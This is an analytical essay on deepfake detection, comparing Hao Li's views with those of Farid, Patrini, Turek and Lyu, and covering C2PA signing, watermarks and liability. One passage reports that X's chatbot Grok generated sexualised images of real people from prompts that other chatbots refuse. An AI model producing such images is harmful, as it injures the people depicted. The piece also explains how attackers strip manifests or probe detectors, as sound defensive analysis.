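On 20 November 2026, TikTok announced a consent-based likeness-detection tool for politicians and accounts with many followers. They can use it to find and report AI-generated content that shows them without their permission, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Users first verify their identity through an outside service and can then receive notifications, according to Kitson's *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (2026).

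The person depicted decides what to report, so the software doesn't have to judge satire or malice. But the tool searches content that is already on the platform, whereas Li wanted content checked before it spread. Like Li's 2019 detector, it also leaves out private citizens, who are least able to draw attention to a fake and correct it.

### Making fakes more expensive

Li doesn't expect any of these measures to stop every fake. In 2021 he told Vitagliano that the goal should be to make convincing fakes "as difficult as possible" to create, so that they could not spread at scale. He compared the problem to spam, saying that filters removed most of the messages and people had learned to be wary of the rest. He similarly told MediaCat UK that one expert may always get past the security, but that stopping most fakes is still "really important".

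A simple model, which is not Li's, shows when this would work. If a fake costs c to make, has a probability p of getting past the defences and brings its maker a gain G when it does, then the expected profit is

pG − c

Suppose a scam video costs $1 to make and earns $20 if it gets through. When half of such videos get through, the scammer makes an average of $9 on each. When only 4% do, the scammer loses an average of 20 cents on each and has reason to stop. But a fake that could swing an election might be worth $1 million to its maker, and its expected profit would still be almost $40,000 at a 4% success rate. The comparison with spam therefore suits mass fraud much better than a single, carefully timed political fake.

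Li didn't say how to keep deepfakes hard to make, and his own work has helped to make them easier. The Davos system removed the need to train a model for each new user. He told MediaCat UK that avatar technology had to become accessible if people were to use it outside film and games. He has good commercial and creative reasons for wanting this, but the same tools can also help people make deepfakes. Much of the software was already open source by 2021, as he noted in Singapore, so a company can do only a limited amount to prevent deepfakes by restricting its own product.

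### Laws against harmful uses

In *Deep dive into deepfakes*, Li supported laws to "prevent an illegal use of these kinds of technologies" and said that deepfake developers should work closely with regulators. The quoted phrase doesn't specify which uses should be illegal. Seven months earlier he had been more cautious, telling Vitagliano that regulation might make sense but that cloning a person isn't necessarily harmful, and that jokes about politicians are a matter of free speech.

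By October 2019, according to Threatpost, Texas had banned deepfakes made with "intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", and California required consent for sexually explicit ones. The Texas ban depends on the maker's intent, which Li also emphasizes, and intent is hard for prosecutors to prove.

By February 2024 Li was less hopeful. He told Combs that it was "very difficult to implement something global" and that the law was not keeping up with the technology. He also said that punishing the maker comes after "the harm has already been done". Most criminal law also punishes people after the harm, and prevents harm mainly by deterring them. But deterrence depends on finding the maker, and a person who posts anonymously from another country has little to fear. Tracing where a fake came from, which interests Li, would therefore be useful even when the fake is easy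 to recognise.

### What Li has said about provenance

Since a perfect fake would contain no flaws to find, some researchers would rather verify genuine recordings. Li has shown interest in the origin of media, but he isn't on record as proposing a verification system. When he told Combs in 2024 that it mattered where a deepfake came from, he was discussing his university's research on detecting and characterising fakes. That kind of research infers a file's origin from the file itself, whereas provenance systems attach a record to the file when someone makes or edits it.

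His clearest comments on such systems are sceptical. In 2021 Vitagliano asked whether people might use digital certificates to own their appearance. Li replied that authentication methods exist, but "once you can see it, you can clone it". He added that even simple measures such as watermarking images "don't get easily adopted because of the extra effort required".

His other appearances don't add a firmer proposal. The World Economic Forum described his 2020 Davos talk as exploring "how we need to react" but didn't mention provenance. The summary of The National's 2024 podcast *AI-generated deepfake videos, why should we worry?*, in which he discussed detection, doesn't mention it either, nor does the topic list for *Pinscreen's Hao Li*, his podcast interview with Fortson for The Sunday Times.

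### How signed media works

The leading technical standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. The standard defines records called Content Credentials. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work.

A camera or editing program writes a manifest, which records how the file was made and edited. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It adds the hash to the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key to see whether the manifest has been changed. To see whether the video has been changed, they can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the manifest.

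A valid credential proves that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and that a particular key signed it. It doesn't prove that the content is true, because someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake and get a valid signature for the recording. Young and colleagues therefore say that a viewer's trust in the content should depend on their trust in the signer.

Li's remark about cloning doesn't count against this system, because a forger who clones a minister's face still can't sign the video as the minister's office without the office's secret key. Keeping keys secret is harder on an ordinary camera that works offline, because its owner might tamper with it. Young and colleagues conclude that such devices need a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware, before anyone can be highly confident in their signatures.

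Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For instance, someone could make a tiny change to a genuine photograph with an AI editor that signs its edits. The photograph would then carry a valid record of AI editing, and a careless viewer might dismiss the whole photograph. They recommend showing where in the image the edits occurred.

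### Watermarks as a backup

A forger can avoid the system by deleting the manifest. An invisible watermark helps because it is part of the picture or sound and can carry an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues consider combining watermarks with manifests the most promising route to reliable results. But they warn against giving the public unrestricted access to watermark detectors, since an attacker could test one altered file after another until the detector no longer found the watermark. Li made much the same argument about deepfake detectors.

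MBZUAI's *The watermark as combination lock* (2026) describes SPDMark, a recent watermark design from researchers at Li's university and Michigan State. Li isn't named as one of them. The system modifies the last stage of a video generator, which turns the model's internal data into pixels. At each of 14 layers, a secret key selects one of four small adjustments. Each choice encodes two bits, so each frame carries 28. The key changes from frame to frame, so the system can detect whether frames have been removed or rearranged.

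Across 16 kinds of damage, including compression and blurring, the detector recovered about 94% of the bits, or roughly 26 of the 28. An unmarked frame would match at least 26 bits by chance only about once in 660,000 tries. But when an attacker retrained the last stage of the generator, accuracy fell to about 65%, or 18 bits, and about 9% of unmarked frames would match at least that many by chance. This kind of watermark also doesn't help if the generator's maker chooses not to add it.

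### Adoption by 2026

Li's doubts about adoption have held up only in part. TikTok began using C2PA credentials in 2024, joining Adobe and OpenAI, according to Chen's *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (2026). When companies build signing into their software, users don't have to make the extra effort that Li considered the obstacle. Young and colleagues also report growing use of the standard. They expected laws taking effect in 2026 to require such methods widely.

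In November 2026 TikTok introduced a second tool that lets all users check whether content is AI-generated, but Chen reports that it covers only material made in apps owned by TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cautioned in 2024 that Content Credentials would not fully solve the problem of deepfakes.

Platforms also have to keep the credentials when people upload files. In January 2026, Young and colleagues still recommended that social media sites preserve the details of edits and let users download complete manifests. This suggests that many sites did not yet do so, though we can't infer from it how often credentials survive an upload.

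Signed media could reduce the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss a recording that a trusted news organisation had signed during filming. But it could also give liars a new excuse to dismiss genuine videos that lack credentials, such as those from witnesses who have old phones or are afraid to be identified. Young and colleagues recognise this danger and call for public education and careful display of results, so that people don't treat unsigned recordings as fake.

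## How other forensic researchers see the problem

Other forensic researchers largely agree with Li that no single detector stays effective. They disagree about whether detection can keep working if detectors are continually updated, and about what should protect people when it fails. Hany Farid helped build the 2019 detector, and Matt Turek managed the DARPA programme that brought Farid and Li together. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, helped develop the blink test. Giorgio Patrini founded Deeptrace, a Dutch security company that tracked deepfakes and built a tool to detect them.

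| Researcher | Can software keep up? | What is detection for? | What else should carry the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 2019: only for a time. 2024: research is catching up | Flagging suspicious posts before they spread | Education, platforms, laws |
| Patrini | 2020: yes, with constant updates | Finding fakes that people can't see | – |
| Turek | 2019: it will improve but probably never be perfect | Making forgery too costly for small groups | – |
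| Farid | 2019: "outgunned". 2026: fakes evade tools he created | Evidence for courts and reporters, screening live calls | Liability, pressure on businesses, trusted news sources |
| Lyu | 2026: software remains useful after human judgement fails | Working alongside provenance | Signed media |

### Patrini and the anti-virus comparison

In June 2019, The Verge reported that Li's team saw deepfakes developing the way computer viruses do, with forgers adapting to each new detector. Li therefore did not expect any detector to last.

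Patrini also compared detection tools to anti-virus software, which engineers keep updating, but he drew the opposite lesson. Even when people can no longer spot deepfakes, he told the BBC in January 2020, "I believe we will be able to build more sophisticated tools to spot them."

Li was thinking of a single version of a detector, while Patrini was thinking of a service that keeps replacing old versions with new ones. Both could agree that a list of known viruses soon goes out of date, and that a computer that receives every update is fairly well protected. But they disagreed about whether detectors can be updated indefinitely, because Li thought in 2019 that some fakes would eventually leave no traces to detect.

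The comparison only partly supports Patrini. A virus has to do something on a computer, such as copy itself or send out data, and security software can watch for that behaviour, whereas a fake video only has to play. If the video matches real footage in every respect, no update to detection software will help.

Updates also take time. Suppose a new generator appears every T months and defenders need L months to retrain their detector. They can then catch the newest fakes for a fraction 1 − L/T of the time. If L is one month, that fraction is 83% when T is six months, 50% when T is two, and zero when T is one. A technician can clean an infected computer after the update arrives, but a voter misled by a fake can't vote again. Farid told Fortson in 2019 that when someone releases a fake 48 hours before an election, "it doesn't matter if we figure out it's fake".

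Patrini also expected slower progress than Li did. He told the BBC that convincing fakes of politicians were hard to make because people know their voices and expressions so well, and that easy tools were years away. Four months earlier, Li had predicted that everyday users would be able to make convincing fakes within six to twelve months. Patrini was closer to the truth, although voices no longer offer the protection he expected. According to Lyu's *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026), a few seconds of audio are now enough to clone a voice, including its pauses and breathing.

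Li later said that detection would catch up, or was catching up, which is close to Patrini's position. The two therefore disagree sharply only over what Li said in 2019.

Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, was more pessimistic than either of them. "I worked on detection for 15 years. It doesn't work," he told Harwell (2019), in *Top AI researchers race to detect 'deepfake' videos*. He was referring to videos on Facebook and WhatsApp, which compress files and so remove many clues. But the detector that Li and Farid published that month worked well on compressed videos.

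### Turek on raising the cost of forgery

Turek told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that defences would continue to improve, but he doubted that they would ever be perfect.

He had told Harwell that an imperfect detector is still worth having. It may not stop governments, which have always been able to manipulate media, but a good enough detector would force groups with fewer resources to use so much computing power on a fake that it was no longer "worth the risk". Li had much the same aim in 2021, to make convincing fakes as difficult as possible to create.

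Fortson reported that DARPA hoped its SemaFor programme would give defenders an advantage, because a forger has to get every detail right while a defender needs to find only one mistake. If software makes 100 independent checks and a fake has a 95% chance of passing each one, the fake's chance of passing all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

But genuine videos have to pass the same checks. If each of 100 independent checks wrongly rejects 1% of genuine videos, about 63% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will fail at least one. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each check could wrongly reject only about one genuine video in 10,000.

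### Why Farid still examines images

Farid told Harwell in June 2019 that "we are outgunned", estimating that 100 people worked on making synthetic video for every one who worked on detecting it. Later that year he told Fortson that a decade earlier he would have called a three-minute video shown in court "nearly impossible to fake", but no longer could.

By January 2026 his laboratory had tested how well people tell real media from fake. People did no better than chance on still images and only slightly better on video, he said in Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026). He expected that slight advantage to disappear within six months.

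That July, Farid said he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images or video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) adds that deepfakes were evading tools he had created. The failure of those tools is closer to what Li predicted, because Li's strongest claim was about software, but it doesn't show that every tool fails.

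Farid can continue his forensic work because much of it depends on measurement. Journalists and researchers contact him daily to authenticate footage, according to Longreads (2026), which summarises a profile of him in *Science*. He uses physics and geometry to analyse features such as the positions of shadows and reflections. A forged photograph of John Kerry with Jane Fonda, from the 2004 US presidential campaign, helped lead him to this approach.

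An analyst can apply such a test to shadows. In a photograph taken in sunlight, the analyst draws a line from the tip of each shadow through the tip of the object that casts it. Under the rules of perspective, these lines must meet at a single point or run parallel. A generator may produce shadows that look natural but break this rule, and someone with a ruler can find the error.

In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says he looks for traces that survive compression and resizing. This kind of evidence is also easier to explain in court. He can name the trace and show the judge and jury where he found it, which he considers far better than telling them that a computer classified the video as fake.

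Farid has a commercial interest in detection. WBUR (2025) lists him as co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal, which develops ways to detect manipulated media. The company began by analysing files and now also screens live video calls. Farid told Scientific American that live fakes will be easier to catch than recorded ones, because the forger has to produce every frame immediately, while the detector can wait five seconds and examine hundreds of frames.

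An early demonstration by Li fits this view. In September 2019 he put Vladimir Putin's face on a magazine editor in real time, and Axios' *Bogus Putin interview reveals a real deepfake threat* (2019) found the result considerably less convincing than typical prerecorded fakes. But live fakes have since improved, and Lyu expects forgers to synthesise whole participants in video calls. He also expects generators to copy how a person moves and speaks in different settings, which would undermine the detector Li and Farid built.

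### Farid's case for liability

Farid doesn't think better detection would stop the most common abuses. He helped Microsoft build PhotoDNA, a program that computes a digital fingerprint of a known child-abuse image and uses it to find copies. He told Scientific American that this works fairly well because the same images of real children keep circulating. It works much less well against AI-made sexual images, because someone can produce 100 new ones in 30 seconds and none will match a known fingerprint.

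He would therefore act against the businesses that make deception cheap and profitable. About two dozen companies host most of the abusive material he has in mind, Apple and Google distribute the apps, and firms such as Visa and PayPal process the payments. On Science Friday, he also included companies whose advertisements run beside the material.

Farid would also let people sue a company that knew, or should have known, that its product would cause harm. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to build a safer product. He pointed out that X's chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of real people from prompts that ChatGPT and Gemini would refuse, so the harm was preventable. In a March 2026 PBS segment by Buhre and Quran, he compared social media with tobacco and told Amna Nawaz that change would need pressure from lawmakers and liability in the courts.

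In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2019, Farid argued for reforming it. He now believes it most likely doesn't cover images that a company's own AI generates, but courts would have to agree.

He is much less hopeful about laws that order platforms to remove content. He worked on early versions of the US Take It Down Act but told Scientific American that the final law was "terrible". The law gives platforms 48 hours to act after a complaint, although most of the damage happens far sooner, and it leaves victims to search for the images themselves.

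Farid's approach avoids much of the detection problem. When a company advertises that its app undresses people in photographs, the app's purpose is clear without analysing pixels. His approach also adds something missing from Li's proposal to make fakes more expensive, because lawsuits raise a company's costs and cutting off its payments reduces its gains, even if its fakes are flawless.

But these measures work best against companies that have customers and assets. They do little to stop a foreign government or someone running free software on a home computer.

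### Lyu on signed media and open tools

In January 2026 Lyu wrote that the main defence would shift "away from human judgment" and towards forensic tools and secure provenance, such as cryptographically signed media. "Simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate," he concluded. He must still see a role for software that analyses pixels, because one of the tools he recommends is his own laboratory's Deepfake-o-Meter.

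Lyu is more confident about provenance than Li was in 2021, before large companies began adding signatures automatically. Detection is still hard under Lyu's combined approach, because forgers can leave their fakes unsigned and the software has to distinguish them from all the genuine recordings that also lack signatures.

The researchers have also made different choices about who should be able to use a detector. Li's team withheld its code. Farid, according to Harwell, wanted news organisations to have access to the same tool. Lyu's Deepfake-o-Meter is free and open-source, according to the University at Buffalo, so both local reporters and forgers can use it.

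Harwell reports that two weeks after Lyu's blink research, a deepfake creator emailed him to say they had solved the problem in their latest fakes. This is stronger evidence than the Deep Video Portraits example for Li's claim that published detectors help forgers, because the creator evidently knew about the research. However, it rests on the creator's word.

### The objection to Li's dual role

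Li builds the technology he warns about. In August 2019 Sam Gregory of Witness told MIT Technology Review that Li and others were "basically trying to make one-image, mobile, and real-time deepfakes". Gregory worried that such tools would be harder to control and would reach many more people. In June he had told Harwell that the Li–Farid detector would protect prominent leaders but not local politicians or journalists. On this view, Li was helping to endanger many more people than the detector would protect.

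Part of what Gregory feared has happened. Farid said in January 2026 that a single image of someone and ten seconds of their voice were enough to imitate them.

Li told Vitagliano in 2021 that researchers must take responsibility for how they use these technologies but can't simply stop, "because someone else will use them anyway". He was talking about using the technologies, but the same argument applies to building them. He told PBS that his main purpose had always been entertainment, and told the BBC that he would sell his software only to businesses.

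Li was right that others would develop the technology even if he stopped. Harwell reports that in May 2019 researchers in Moscow presented a system that could make a convincing fake from a few still photographs. Fortson cites Deeptrace's figure of more than 100,000 people on deepfake forums.

But the technology might have arrived later, which would have given defenders more time. Anyone in the field can also make Li's argument, so it can't show that the field as a whole should continue. It also doesn't settle how to release a product. Farid's comparison of Grok with ChatGPT and Gemini suggests that a company's safeguards matter even when rivals offer similar technology. Selling only to businesses is one such safeguard, and a better answer to Gregory than the claim that someone else would do it.

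Li's dual role has also helped forensic researchers, because he supplied the good fakes they need to test their detectors. That need justifies making fakes in a laboratory, but it doesn't by itself justify developing a commercial product.

Researchers on both sides have commercial interests. Pinscreen sells face synthesis, and a warning that such technology will soon be perfect is also good publicity. Farid's doubts about people's ability to spot fakes by eye help justify GetReal's software, and Patrini's confidence in updating detectors suited a company that made one. Their statements against their own interests deserve extra weight. Farid acknowledged that fakes were evading tools he had created, and Patrini's company thought the panic over deepfakes was overblown.

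### What courts, newsrooms and platforms need

Li and Farid disagree less than they appear to, because they often have different users in mind. A court has time to examine the original file, question witnesses and hear an expert explain the evidence. A detector that gives only a score is of little use in court, even if the score is usually right.

A newsroom has less time, but it can call the people involved, look for other footage and delay publication. Farid told Nawaz that he would much rather wait until the next morning for accurate news than "be lied to for the intervening 12 hours". A reporter can treat a detector's result as one lead among several.

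Platforms depend much more heavily on detection software because they have to judge huge numbers of compressed files within seconds. Li's pessimism is therefore most relevant to them. Farid's main requirement is a low rate of false alarms. He told Scientific American that if a program keeps labeling real people as fake, users will ignore it as they ignore car alarms.

Those alarms are right more often when fakes are more common. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported in October 2026 that Farid estimates half of widely viewed online content is fake. If a detector that was right 97% of the time checked only that content, about 97% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 3% when only one item in 1,000 is fake.
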